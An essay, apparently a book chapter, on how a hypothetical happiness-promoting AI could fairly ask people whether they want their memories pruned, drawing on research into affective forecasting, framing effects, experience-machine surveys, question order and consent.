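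This reply works best for unprecedented lives. A respondent can refuse pruning because she wants to remember hearing a song with her sister, and she doesn't need to know how a pruned life feels to want that. Not knowing how it feels matters most under F, where the AI may predict her feelings better than she can. But even if the AI predicted her feelings perfectly, it wouldn't know from that whether she meant feelings when she talked about happiness.

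### When the choice changes the person choosing

Pruning might also change what she cares about. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person facing such a change should combine the preferences of her past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. Suppose her present self scores pruning at 0 and her pruned self would score it at 10, while both score leaving her memories alone at 6. Pruning wins if the pruned self's weight is above 0.6. Paul objects that this treats a future self like another person whose preferences have to be counted. Another difficulty is that the pruned self will exist only if the AI prunes.

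Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, agree with Paul that people facing these choices are ignorant in an unusual way, but think they can still choose rationally. They argue that before a transformative experience, a person doesn't know what all the possible outcomes are, whereas in ordinary uncertainty she just doesn't know which one will happen. A new parent might discover a kind of tiredness in which she can still function reasonably well, or find that her child's sociability affects how much she enjoys company. She couldn't have assigned probabilities to these outcomes because they hadn't occurred to her.

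They suggest that she add a catch-all to her list for whatever she can't yet name. To value an outcome, including the catch-all, she should ask how someone exactly like her, but more aware, would judge it. If v₁ to vₙ are the scores that a more aware version of her might give an outcome, and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities, then:

current score = p₁v₁ + … + pₙvₙ

A respondent might think there is a 30% chance that her more aware self would score pruning at 9 and a 70% chance that she would score it at 2. She should then score pruning at 4.1 and prefer keeping her memories, which scores 6. The simple formula assumes she expects only her scores to change, not her probabilities for the events themselves.

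Steele and Stefánsson also require that her awareness grow without any other change that makes her less enlightened. Memory pruning seems to break this condition, because a pruned person knows what pruning is like but has forgotten much of what it replaced. So her present self has no general duty to defer to her pruned self.

To help evaluate the catch-all, Steele and Stefánsson suggest looking at how surprises turned out in similar decisions. They mention a pessimistic rule for environmental interventions, which treats all surprises as bad, and suggest that surprises after a career change are more mixed. It is unclear which decisions memory pruning resembles, and the choice has a large effect. If the AI assigns a 20% chance to an unforeseen effect that would reduce pruning's score under F from 10 to 0, the expected score under F falls to 8. A perfectly reliable answer about F and L is then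 worth 1, half as much as before.

### Errors in predicting feelings

Most people don't share Paul's doubts and will readily predict how a new life would feel. Psychologists have found that these predictions are often wrong. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who named the study of such predictions "affective forecasting", argued that people overestimate how strongly and for how long events will affect them. In a 1998 study by Gilbert, Wilson and others, junior academics expected that failing to get tenure would make them much less happy for years. Academics who had failed to get it were about as happy as those who had succeeded.

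Linda Levine and colleagues objected in 2012 that many such studies had compared answers to different questions. Participants predicted how they would feel about an event, but later reported how they felt in general. When both questions were clearly about the event, people predicted the strength of their feelings fairly well. Wilson and Gilbert replied that people also overestimated their feelings in studies without this mismatch.

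The dispute matters for memory pruning because F is about how a person feels through the day, including the many hours when she isn't thinking about her memory. Even if Levine and colleagues are right, a respondent could accurately predict how sad she would be when she noticed a gap in her memory and still have a poor idea of how she would usually feel.

Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does living in California make people happy?*, studied predictions about life in a different place. They surveyed 1,993 students in the Midwest and Southern California. Some rated their own satisfaction with life, and others estimated the satisfaction of a similar student in one of the two regions. Students in both regions reported the same overall satisfaction, but those rating someone else expected Californians to be more satisfied. Climate seemed more important to them when they judged someone in the other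 region than someone in their own.

Californians were much happier with their weather than Midwesterners were, according to Econlib's (2010) summary of the study. People wrongly thought that this would make much difference to Californians' lives as a whole. Schkade and Kahneman call this a focusing illusion, in which people give too much weight to whatever has their attention. The study's comparison depends on Midwesterners and Californians using the satisfaction scale in the same way.

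Schkade and Kahneman originally wanted to know whether people could predict how a changed climate would affect future generations, according to a passage quoted in *Focusing Illusion, Climate Change, and Demagoguery*. They used California as a substitute for these lives that nobody had yet lived. They suspected that people would exaggerate the changed climate's effect on happiness by underestimating how well later generations would adapt.

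*Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) compared patients with kidney failure on haemodialysis, in which a machine filters their blood, with healthy people of the same age, sex, race and education. Participants estimated their mood in a typical week, then recorded their actual mood repeatedly for a week on a handheld device, so the results depended less on memory than those of an ordinary survey.

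The World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings* lists 49 respondents for the study by Riis and colleagues. On a five-step scale, patients rated their typical mood at 0.78 on average and healthy people rated theirs at 0.67. Healthy people's recorded moods were slightly better than patients', but neither difference was statistically significant. Such a small study could have missed a moderate difference, but healthy people had expected patients to be clearly less happy. The researchers concluded that patients had largely, if not completely, adapted to their condition, and that healthy people had failed to anticipate this.

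Kidney patients made a similar mistake about health. The British Psychological Society reported that they predicted their mood would be much better if they had never had the illness. Most of them had presumably been healthy at some point, so having lived a similar life doesn't guarantee a good prediction.

The same errors can get into an AI's training data. The AI Safety Book's *Happiness* describes a model trained on human ratings to score the well-being in written scenarios. It gave −6 to touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a plugged-in charger, and a score like that is useful for blocking a dangerous suggestion. But the raters were judging descriptions, so their scores for a life on dialysis would probably reflect what healthy people expect it to be like, and a model trained on those scores would learn that expectation as a fact about patients.

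### What carries over to unprecedented lives

The focusing illusion probably does carry over. A question about F and L is designed to draw attention to one difference between two lives, so a respondent may overestimate both the joy of hearing a song as if for the first time and the pain of losing the memory. In either life, she would still spend most of her time working, commuting and talking to her family.

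Agreement between respondents is also weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Two people who each answered correctly 60% of the time could together justify pruning, but only if their mistakes were independent. Students in the Midwest and California, for example, made the same mistake about the weather. If a whole population imagines pruning in the same misleading way, asking more of its members will make the AI more confident without making it more accurate.

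ISSEP's *Bored?* describes hedonic adaptation as people's tendency to react less intensely to something they meet repeatedly. Memory pruning would prevent this, at least for pleasures. People often go wrong by imagining the first day of a new life and assuming that every later day will feel the same, but with pruning that assumption might be roughly correct. The dialysis study therefore shows only that a respondent's usual way of predicting her contentment has failed in other situations, not that she would overestimate the contentment of a pruned life.

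These studies also measured people's predictions of feelings, not their judgements of value. A healthy person who wrongly expects kidney patients to be miserable can still be right to want working kidneys. Similarly, a respondent might badly misjudge how a pruned life would feel and still know that she wants to keep her past.

### Testing for a stable answer

An answer is stable if the person would give it again when the question is worded differently but still fairly, at different times and after learning more. The AI can't tell from one reply whether an answer is stable, but it can ask again under different conditions and see what changes.

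Asking can begin with a brief description of the situation and no discussion. *Simple and composite partial preferences* calls such questions "one-step hypotheticals" and contrasts them with cases that set off a longer chain of reasoning. In its example, ten firefighters could save a relic from the fire at Notre-Dame, with a 10% chance that all of them die. To answer, a person has to combine views about relics, courage and risk, so the answer may be new even to them. A quick reaction is more likely to reflect something the person already felt. It may still be a poor guide in a strange case, and Armstrong would give less weight to preferences about extreme situations because familiar associations may no longer hold.

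The choices should include "I don't know" and "neither". Without them, a respondent with no view must choose F or L, and her guess will look like a preference. "Neither" can also reveal a reading the AI hasn't listed. For example, another respondent might accept pruning for songs but not for anything she shared with other people, which is a better option than either of the AI's plans.

The AI should record her first answer and then ask for her reasons. If she says that she would otherwise get bored, her answer rests on a prediction, and the AI can tell her what it expects would happen. If she says that a life she couldn't remember wouldn't be hers, her answer rests on a value. But people don't always know their own reasons, and asking for them can change what people choose. In a 1993 experiment by Wilson and colleagues, students who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster were less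 satisfied with it a few weeks later than students who hadn't.

Next, the AI should present the facts, including dull ones. Describing a whole day in the pruned life, with its meals and emails, may counteract the focusing illusion. The AI must say which parts are its own predictions, because nobody's experience can confirm them. It should then wait until the person's memory of the conversation has faded and ask again, since someone who gives the same answer after five minutes may only be trying to be consistent.

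| What happens | What it suggests | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Her answer and reasons stay the same | She has a stable answer | Use it, after checking any predictions it rests on |
| New facts change her answer, which then holds | She had misjudged what the life involves | Use the later answer |
| Her answer changes as she compares reasons, then holds | She hadn't decided how to value it | Use the later answer, and record that it is new |
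| Her answer keeps changing without new facts or reasons | She may have no preference | Stop treating her replies as evidence for F or L |

A rough calculation shows how much the delay can add. Suppose half of all respondents have an answer and report it correctly 90% of the time, while the others have no preference and choose F or L randomly each time. For people with no preference, the calculation keeps pruning's average score of 5. A single answer is then worth 0.5, the same as an answer that is right 70% of the time. If the AI prunes only when someone says F twice, the value rises to 0.67. The AI needs to ask again only if the first answer was F, because after L it would leave the person's memories alone anyway. The second question is worth asking if the burden of an interruption is below 0.34.

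The improvement is modest because people without a preference still answer F both times in a quarter of cases. If they remembered and repeated their first reply, most of the improvement would disappear, and the value would be about 0.55. A stable answer can also rest on a mistake. Students who thought Californians were happier would probably have said so again a month later. Asking twice helps identify answers that were only guesses, but correcting a shared mistake takes facts, which the AI may not have about an unprecedented life.

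### Helping people form an answer

If people have no answer, the AI could leave their memories alone. That scores 6 under either reading, and Armstrong points out that people needn't settle the ethics of situations they never create. He also warns that asking questions can create preferences, and that longer interactions can create more extreme ones, so a conversation about F and L could create the preference that the AI was supposed to discover.

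The best case for asking anyway is that people often form their values in response to questions. Most people had no view about brain death until medicine could keep a heart beating after the brain had stopped working. Armstrong himself describes moral reasoning as starting with firm intuitions about loosely defined things, meeting cases that don't fit, and having to work out what to do with the intuitions. Philosophers invent thought experiments to provoke this. A view that someone reaches by comparing good reasons can be genuine even if she formed it only recently.

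Refusing to ask also decides the matter. If the AI always keeps to familiar lives, people who would have welcomed pruning after thinking about it lose 4 points and never learn that they had the option. Their preferences about the future then depend on the situations they happen to have encountered.

This argument is strongest when a preference is underdefined, because a conversation then has no existing answer to distort. The AI can therefore start with brief questions to find out whether a person already has a view, and offer a longer discussion only if she seems not to. She should know that she is making up her mind, hear the best reasons on both sides, and be free to end up with no view.

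An answer formed this way is a decision, and she may want to revise it. Paul's work on transformative experience suggests that a person can't fully know beforehand who she will be after a change like pruning. If the AI fades a memory, she also loses some of what she would need to reconsider. An AI that has helped someone reach F should therefore record when and how she reached it, and ask her again before doing anything it can't undo.

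## Wording the question without supplying the answer

The wording of a question may influence a respondent who hasn't decided whether she wants her memories pruned. If the AI asks whether she would like a favourite song to feel new every time, she thinks about the song. If it asks whether it may erase her memories of hearing the song, she thinks about what she would lose. Both questions describe the same plan, so if she answers them differently, the difference is a framing effect, a change caused by the wording rather than the facts.

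### Preferences built on the spot

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found early evidence of such effects in gambling. In experiments published in 1971, they offered people pairs of bets. One bet might give a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the two bets pay almost the same. Many people chose the safer bet to play but put a higher price on the riskier one. The usual explanation is that choosing draws attention to the odds, while naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money. Lichtenstein and Slovic later got the same result with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

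Slovic and others concluded that people asked for a preference often construct one from whatever the question brings to mind. In *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993), John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson explained how this might work. People have several methods of deciding and pick one that suits the task and the effort they are willing to make. A shopper might weigh every feature of every product, or rule out everything above a certain price and take the most familiar of the rest. Each method uses different information, so the same shopper can choose different products depending on how the shop displays them.

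These findings are about how much people like something, but Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, asked whether people always know if they like it at all. The title refers to the scene in Mark Twain's novel in which Tom makes whitewashing a fence look so appealing that his friends trade their belongings for a turn.

In the first experiment, 146 students at Berkeley heard that Ariely, their professor, would be reading from Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass* for 15 minutes. Half had to say whether they would pay $2 to listen, and the other half whether they would listen for $2. Only 3% of the first group would pay, while 59% of the second would listen for $2. The students then learned that the reading was free. Among those who had considered paying, 35% wanted to know when and where it was, compared with 8% of those who had considered being paid.

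In the second experiment, students at MIT also named prices for readings of one, three and six minutes. Students who had first considered paying offered money, and those who had first considered being paid demanded it. Both groups named larger sums for longer readings, so each student's answers seemed to reflect a settled taste. Similarly, a respondent who had agreed to pruning for songs might ask for more, first for films and then for holidays, but her consistency would prove little about her first answer.

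A price could be a hint about quality, since people rarely charge for something unpleasant. The researchers designed the third experiment to rule this out. Students heard a minute of the poem, saw both questions on the same page, and used the last digit of their social security number to find out which one to answer. Of those who considered paying, 49% would attend for free, compared with 9% of those who considered being paid. The students had sampled the experience and knew that chance had picked their question, but the question still affected their answers. So an AI can't prevent a wording from influencing a respondent just by showing her the alternative.

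The effect has limits. Ariely and colleagues chose an ambiguous experience, and in the third experiment both groups wanted to be paid to attend, on average $4.46 in one and $1.13 in the other. In their earlier work, an arbitrary number changed what students would pay for wine, but the students still priced the better bottle above the ordinary one. Other economists repeated one of those earlier experiments, which used unpleasant sounds, and found a much weaker effect. Wording can change people's answers a lot when they have little else to go on, but it rarely overrides everything they know. Memory pruning is at least as ambiguous as a poetry reading, and the AI can't offer a one-minute sample of it.

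### Questions about the experience machine

The closest tests of questions about unprecedented happiness use a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank, unaware that none of it was real. He expected most people to refuse, and took this as evidence that they care about more than how life feels. The choice resembles the one between F and L, because people who accept the machine get better feelings but give up something other than feelings.

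Most people refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the scenario to 79 first-year students, and 84% preferred reality. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) used a shorter version, and 71% preferred reality.

Felipe De Brigard (2010) suspected that people were only keeping the life they had, so he reversed the starting point. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education described it, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life has been a computer program, and offers to unplug you. De Brigard told one group of students nothing about their real lives, a second group that they were really in a maximum security prison, and a third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

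Weijers tried to remove the starting point by asking his students to advise a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, where he had enjoyed himself far more. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, put two more versions to adults in the United States. In one, all of the respondent's family and friends had already moved into their own machines.

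| Version of the question | Study | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| You live in reality (Nozick's scenario) | Weijers | 84% |
| You live in the machine and know nothing about reality | De Brigard | 54% |
| You live in the machine and are really a millionaire | De Brigard | 50% |
| You live in the machine and are really in prison | De Brigard | 13% |
| Boris has lived in both and is happier in the machine | Weijers | 45% |
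| Boris has lived in both and is equally happy in each | Rowland | 90% |
| You live in reality (2018 version) | Weijers | 58% |
| You live in reality but your family and friends have left it | Weijers | 32% |

Comparing the two starting points gives a rough estimate of how many people prefer whatever life they have. When people started in reality, 16% chose the machine, so at most 16% would choose it regardless of where they started. When people started in the machine and knew nothing about their real lives, 54% chose reality, so at most 54% would choose reality regardless of where they started. At least 30% would therefore answer differently depending on where the question places them.

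This estimate is loose because it compares students in different countries and because De Brigard's 54% was 13 people out of 24. Using Hindriks and Douven's 71% instead of the 84% lowers the share whose answer depends on the starting point from 30% to 17%. The prison version doesn't belong in this calculation, because anyone might want to stay out of prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives only that version's 13% when describing De Brigard's results, which makes the preference for one's present state look much stronger than it was.

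Weijers's questions about Boris separate the causes better. In his 2018 slides, he attributes 16 points of the 40-point difference between Nozick's scenario and the Boris one to removing distractions from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and only 12 to neutralising the starting point. An earlier run with slightly different wording found that the starting point made about the same difference. In that run, 60% recommended the machine to a Boris who had lived both in it and in reality, and 48% to a Boris who was only offered a place in it. That gap just missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

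Some of people's attachment to their present lives is also reasonable. The philosopher Basil Smith pointed out that someone who leaves De Brigard's machine loses everyone she knows. Weijers's 2018 results support him, since refusals fell from 58% to 32% when family and friends had already gone. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), however, De Brigard still attributes the refusals mainly to status quo bias, and adds risk aversion.

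Rowland's question removed the starting point and the difference in happiness, and 73 of his 81 respondents still told Boris to choose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the study badly flawed because respondents couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland had asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. People who didn't care would also have split about evenly between the two boxes. A better criticism is that even a slight concern for reality decides the choice when the lives are equally happy. Rowland's question can therefore show that most people give reality some weight, but not how much happiness they would give up for it. In Weijers's version, where the machine was much more enjoyable, fewer than half chose reality.

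The same applies to memory pruning. If the AI asks whether people would rather keep their memories when both lives feel equally good, nearly everyone may say yes. The AI would then learn that memory matters to them, but not whether they would give up 4 points of contentment to keep their memories.

Many respondents also answered a different question from the one they were asked. In Weijers's study, 34% of those who refused the machine had rejected part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, tested the claim that philosophers' training protects them from such failures of imagination, and found these failures in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the other people who did. He also found that some people who refused the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter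 it.

Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill, and acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. According to the encyclopedia, this changes more than the wording, because a person who takes the pill feels different but still lives in the real world. Memory pruning is closer to the pill. A pruned person hears a real song, with real friends, so an AI that compared pruning to life in a tank would invite objections that don't apply to pruning. Kelly Inglis (2021) instead described a future in which machines gave everyone pure pleasure with no simulated life. Only 5.3% of her respondents thought this a good future to aim for, but she had asked about all of humanity, which involves much more than what each person wants for herself.

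Niskanen Center's *choosing the experience machine* argues that people's actions show their attachment to reality better than hypothetical choices like these do. That is a fair point about virtual reality, which people can already buy. But nobody has yet been able to accept or refuse a pruned life, so an AI has to start with the hypothetical question.

### Questions that come earlier in the conversation

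A question can also affect the answer to the next one. In 1988, Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz asked students how happy they were with their lives and how often they went on dates. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, with a correlation of −0.12, but the correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first. Students who were asked about dating first seemed to judge their whole lives by what they had just been thinking about.

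Schwarz, Strack and Hans-Peter Mai found something similar in 1991 with questions about marriage and life satisfaction. The correlation between the answers was 0.32 when the general question came first and 0.67 when the marriage question came first. It fell to 0.18 when an introduction presented the two questions as a pair. People had apparently taken "life" to mean the rest of their lives, since they had just described their marriages.

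Later work has found much smaller effects. Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi reviewed the studies in 2005 and concluded that question order usually makes little difference. In 2018, Many Labs 2, a replication project, repeated the marriage study with thousands of people and found an effect close to zero and slightly in the opposite direction.

Question order can still matter in a large and careful survey. Angus Deaton and Arthur Stone studied an experiment by the polling company Gallup, which asked a random half of its respondents about politics before they rated their lives. Those people gave lower ratings, and Deaton calculated that the drop was nearly as large as the effect of becoming unemployed. Gallup later put a question about personal life between the two topics, and most of the drop disappeared.

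People usually have some idea of how their lives are going before anyone asks, which may be why the question-order effect so often fails to appear. They have no such idea about life with some memories pruned, so the failed replications are less reassuring here than for ordinary surveys. If an AI has just asked someone how often she looks at old photographs, it has good reason to distrust her answer about losing memories. It could ask about pruning first, or put an unrelated question in between.

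### What people mean by "happy"

Psychologists usually measure happiness by pleasant feelings, the absence of unpleasant ones, and satisfaction with life. The everyday word seems to include more. In 2011, Jonathan Phillips, Luke Misenheimer and Joshua Knobe reported experiments in which people read about characters who felt good and were pleased with their lives. People were less willing to call a character happy if they thought her life was a bad one. Whether they called a character unhappy depended much more on her feelings alone.

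People are less willing to call someone happy if they think she is a bad person. Phillips, Knobe and colleagues found in *True happiness* (2017) that differences in the feelings people attributed to the characters could not explain this. Academic researchers showed the same effect, including those who study happiness. So when asked whether someone would be "happy", people may answer whether her life would be good, even if they are experts who would define the word differently.

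This is awkward for an AI that has to choose between F and L, because each obvious substitute for "happy" favours one of them.

| Question about the two lives | What the respondent may be judging |
|---|---|
| In which would you feel more content? | Her mood from moment to moment |
| In which would you be happier? | Her mood, and perhaps whether the life is a good one |
| With which would you be more satisfied? | Her life as a whole, looking back |
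| In which would you be doing better? | Health, relationships and achievements as well as mood |
| Which would you choose? | All of these, and her duties to other people |

"Content" nearly implies reading F, and "satisfied" favours reading L because people judge their satisfaction by looking back. If the AI replaces "happy" with either word to make the question clearer, it largely answers the question for the people it is asking. The main version should use "happy", the word in the AI's instructions.

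The other words are useful for comparison. If someone expects to feel more content in the pruned life but says she would not be happier there, she can't mean by happiness only what F describes. Her answer is better evidence of what she means than her choice between the two lives, which might depend on a promise to her sister or a distrust of technology. Weijers and Rowland tried to keep such concerns out by asking what Boris should do "for himself", but respondents don't always follow an instruction like that. Some people who refused Nozick's machine cited responsibilities to others, although Nozick had told his readers to ignore those responsibilities.

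The AI shouldn't ask her both questions in a row. As in the marriage study, she might assume that two similar questions must have different answers, and invent a difference between contentment and happiness to be helpful. It can ask the two questions to different people, or to the same person on different days.

### Defending an answer one did not give

Asking people for their reasons can't reliably show whether the wording of a question produced their answer, because people can give reasons for almost any answer they believe to be theirs. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch, and some explained their choice with details that appeared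 only in the face they had turned down. The researchers called this choice blindness.

Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tried the trick on moral opinions in 2012. People filled in a survey on a clipboard, which secretly reversed the meaning of two statements they had rated. When the researchers discussed the answers with them, 69% missed at least one of the reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of their original answers. In a 2018 study of political attitudes, the three researchers and others found that some people's views had moved towards the false answer a week later. The shift was larger among those who had given arguments for that answer.

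People have usually thought about their moral and political opinions before. Someone who is asked about memory pruning for the first time would presumably be easier to mislead, and an AI could do it by accident. If it summarised her hesitant reply as "So you'd like your favourite songs to feel new", she might accept the summary, give reasons for it, and come to believe it. The AI should therefore store her exact words and read those back when it returns to the subject.

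Reasons are still worth having, because they can show that a respondent has misunderstood the question. Someone who refuses pruning because she expects to forget her children's names is refusing a different plan from the one described. But a good explanation is weak evidence that a respondent would have given the same answer to a differently worded question, so the AI has to reword the question to find out.

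### Advice from surveys on unfamiliar goods

Economists have had to ask the public about things it has never bought. After the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, lawyers and officials wanted to know how much the damage mattered to Americans who would never go there. One method was to ask people what they would pay to prevent another spill. Many economists distrusted the answers, so the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) appointed a panel, led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, to evaluate such surveys. In 1993 the panel concluded that the surveys could provide useful evidence if they met strict conditions.

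The panel wanted respondents to vote for or against a specific programme at a stated cost, rather than name a figure for nature in general. It wanted interviewers to describe the programme accurately, remind people what else they could do with the money, let them decline to vote, and check afterwards what they had understood and why they voted as they did. Where two designs seemed equally good, the panel preferred the one likely to produce the lower value.

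Most of this advice suits memory pruning. The AI should ask about a specific plan, because people give unreliable answers to general questions about well-being. Weijers found that people will confidently deny that something they never experience can make their lives worse, then contradict themselves when asked about an insult behind their backs. Answers to "Does happiness require memory?" would probably be no more reliable. The AI should also present alternatives to the plan. For example, someone who is tired of a song could stop listening to it for a year.

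The panel also wanted evidence that answers respond to the size of what is being offered. In one well-known study from the period, people would pay on average about $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000, so the amount barely changed with the number of birds. The AI could run the same check by asking some people about fading their memories of a single song and others about fading their memories of every repeated pleasure. If both groups gave the same answers, they would be reacting to the idea of pruning and not to how much of their past they would lose.

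The scores in the example show that the preference for cautious designs makes sense for pruning too. Suppose a wording leads 30% of the people who mean L to answer F, and affects nobody else. If F and L are equally likely, this happens 15% of the time and loses 6 points each time, so the value of the question falls from 2 to 1.1. A wording that leads 30% of the people who mean F to answer L causes mistakes equally often, but each one loses only 4 points, so the value falls to 1.4. If the AI can't word the question neutrally, the wording should lean towards leaving memories alone.

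Critics of these surveys, including the economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman, replied that better interviews wouldn't help if people had no preference to report and were just expressing goodwill towards nature. People asked about unprecedented lives may also have no preference to report. The panel's rules can remove avoidable mistakes, but they can't create a preference. An interview that follows all of them also still uses a single wording.

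### Splitting the sample across wordings

To find out how much the wording matters, the AI can write several fair versions of the question and give each to a random group of respondents. Two obvious versions don't qualify:

- Would you like your favourite pleasures to feel new every time?
- May I erase your memories of the things you enjoy most?

The first leaves out the loss and the second leaves out the gain. Showing half the sample each of them would produce a large difference in the answers, but only because each group had learned half the facts. A fair version gives both. It might describe the present situation like this:

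*At present you remember earlier times you heard a favourite song, and it usually moves you a little less each time. I could fade those memories. Every hearing would then feel like the first, and you could not recall the earlier ones or who was with you. In which life would you be happier?*

Following De Brigard, another version starts from the opposite side:

*Imagine that your memories of favourite songs have always faded. Every hearing feels like the first, and you cannot recall the earlier ones or who was with you. I could make those memories last. You would then remember them, and the song would usually move you a little less each time. In which life would you be happier?*

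Respondents can answer "the life where memories fade", "the life where they last", "neither" or "I don't know". Half of each group should see the fading life listed first. If the change would be permanent, the AI needs to say so. It also needs to use the same verb throughout, since "erase" sounds worse than "fade" and "refresh" sounds better than both.

The reversed version has its own weakness, because a respondent can imagine a life in which memories have always faded but can't give up her actual attachment to the past while she answers. Smith's point about relationships also applies, because someone who has always lived without these memories has organised her friendships around not having them. The AI could add to the question that her friends and family would be the same in both lives.

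Some respondents should see only one of the lives and rate it. Ariely and colleagues describe a study in which people priced small and large quantities of goods such as toilet paper and tuna. The price difference was two and a half times as large when the same people saw both quantities as when each person saw only one. The two lives in the pruning question differ only in memory, so showing them side by side is likely to strengthen the focusing illusion.

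Suppose the AI divides 400 people equally among four versions and finds that these shares pick the life where memories fade (the figures are invented):

| Starting point | "Happier" | "More content" |
|---|---|---|
| Memories last, as now | 30% | 45% |
| Memories have always faded | 50% | 65% |

The difference between the rows is a framing effect. When the AI asked which life would be happier, changing the starting point moved the result by 20 points, so at least about a fifth of people would answer according to where the question placed them. The difference between the columns instead suggests that about 15% of people expect to be more content with faded memories but not happier, which counts against F as an account of what they mean by happiness.

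If the AI had used only the bottom-right version, it would have reported that nearly two thirds of people favoured pruning. The average of the four is 47.5%, which looks like an even split and hides both differences. The AI should report all four figures with the exact wordings, along with how many people answered "neither" or "I don't know". With 100 people in each group, chance could move any figure by about 10 points, so the AI shouldn't read much into small gaps. De Brigard's groups of 24 were too small to detect any but the largest differences.

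Splitting the sample requires more people but no more of each person's time, because each still answers one question. If only one person's answer matters, the AI can ask her the second version after she has had time to forget the first. It should also choose its wordings before it sees any replies, or it could keep the one that brought the answer it wanted.

### Whether any wording is neutral

One objection is that no neutral wording exists, because every description mentions some facts before others and leaves most out. On this view, if preferences come from the question, an AI that averages answers across four wordings has only averaged four influences, and whoever wrote the wordings has decided the result.

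The AI can do without a neutral wording if it knows which answers depend on the wording. In the experience machine studies, respondents asked to imagine they were already in the machine split about evenly when they were told nothing about their real lives, but hardly anyone chose to leave when that meant waking up in prison. Rowland's respondents overwhelmingly picked reality when happiness was equal. It would take a very strange wording to reverse the prison result or Rowland's. If an answer does change with the starting point, the respondent's view is weaker than it sounded, which the AI can learn only by trying more than one wording.

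Some wordings are better than others, even though none is neutral. In a 1999 paper on measuring constructed preferences, Payne, Bettman and David Schkade compared the problem to building a house. Many designs are acceptable, but a building code can still rule out the unsafe ones. Similarly, a question about pruning that leaves out the loss of memories is a bad one, even if we don't know which wording is best.

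But the reply is right about the choice of wordings. All four versions in the example assume that a person's happiness belongs to her alone, and that she can judge two lives from short descriptions. If those assumptions mislead people, they mislead every group equally, so comparing the groups won't reveal the problem. The AI can reduce the risk by showing its drafts to people who strongly favour pruning and people who strongly oppose it, and using only descriptions that both accept as fair. It can also ask respondents afterwards what they wish the question had mentioned, and use their answers to write the next version.

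## Choosing whom to ask

Once the AI has a fair question, it has to decide who should answer it. A respondent can offer permission to act, evidence about what people mean by happiness, or both. Someone who has lived for years with faded memories could tell the AI more about that life than anyone else. But before fading her neighbour's memories, the AI would need consent from the neighbour, who knows almost nothing about what she would be agreeing to.

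### The person whose life would change

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave two reasons for leaving people to run their own lives. Each person is sovereign over her own body and mind, and she usually knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than outsiders do. The second reason is weaker for decisions about memory pruning, because people often predict their feelings badly and nobody has experienced a pruned life. But the first reason doesn't depend on knowledge. For example, a patient may refuse an operation even if her surgeon understands it much better than she does.

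Her refusal should therefore protect her memories even if the AI thinks she is mistaken. Her consent is also necessary, but it may rest on a misunderstanding, and in the example, agreeing by mistake would harm her more than refusing by mistake. The AI should ask for her permission only after telling her what it has learned from other people.

The AI could also ask whoever told it to promote happiness, just as a program in HappyFaces can ask the person who labelled its pictures. The operator might be able to say that they meant contentment. That would settle what the operator wanted, but it wouldn't give the AI permission to fade the memories of someone who objects.

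### People who have lived something similar

In *What Utilitarianism Is*, a chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill proposed that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, regardless of any feeling of moral obligation to prefer it. Philosophers call these people competent judges. Mill trusted those who could still enjoy both kinds of pleasure, because he thought many people lose their taste for demanding pleasures when they have no time or opportunity for them.

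Locked-in syndrome shows why it matters to ask people who have experienced a situation. People with the condition are conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak, usually after a brainstem stroke, and many communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. Healthy people may assume that such a life isn't worth living. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association and asked each patient to rate their well-being from −5 (as bad as the worst period of their life) to +5 (as good as the best period before the syndrome).

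Of the 65 patients who gave usable answers, 47 (72%) rated their lives at 0 or above, which the researchers counted as happy. Their median rating was +3. The other 18 patients had a median of −4, so few people were in the middle.

The figure of 72% leaves out 103 of the people invited. Depending on how many of them were happy, the share of the association's members who were happy could be anywhere from 28% to 89%. The true share is probably below 72%, because patients who returned the questionnaire without completing the well-being questions had more pain and less education than the rest. Most patients also needed a carer's help to answer, and some may not have wanted to tell the carer they were miserable. Bruno and colleagues acknowledge that most of these problems would make patients seem happier than they were.

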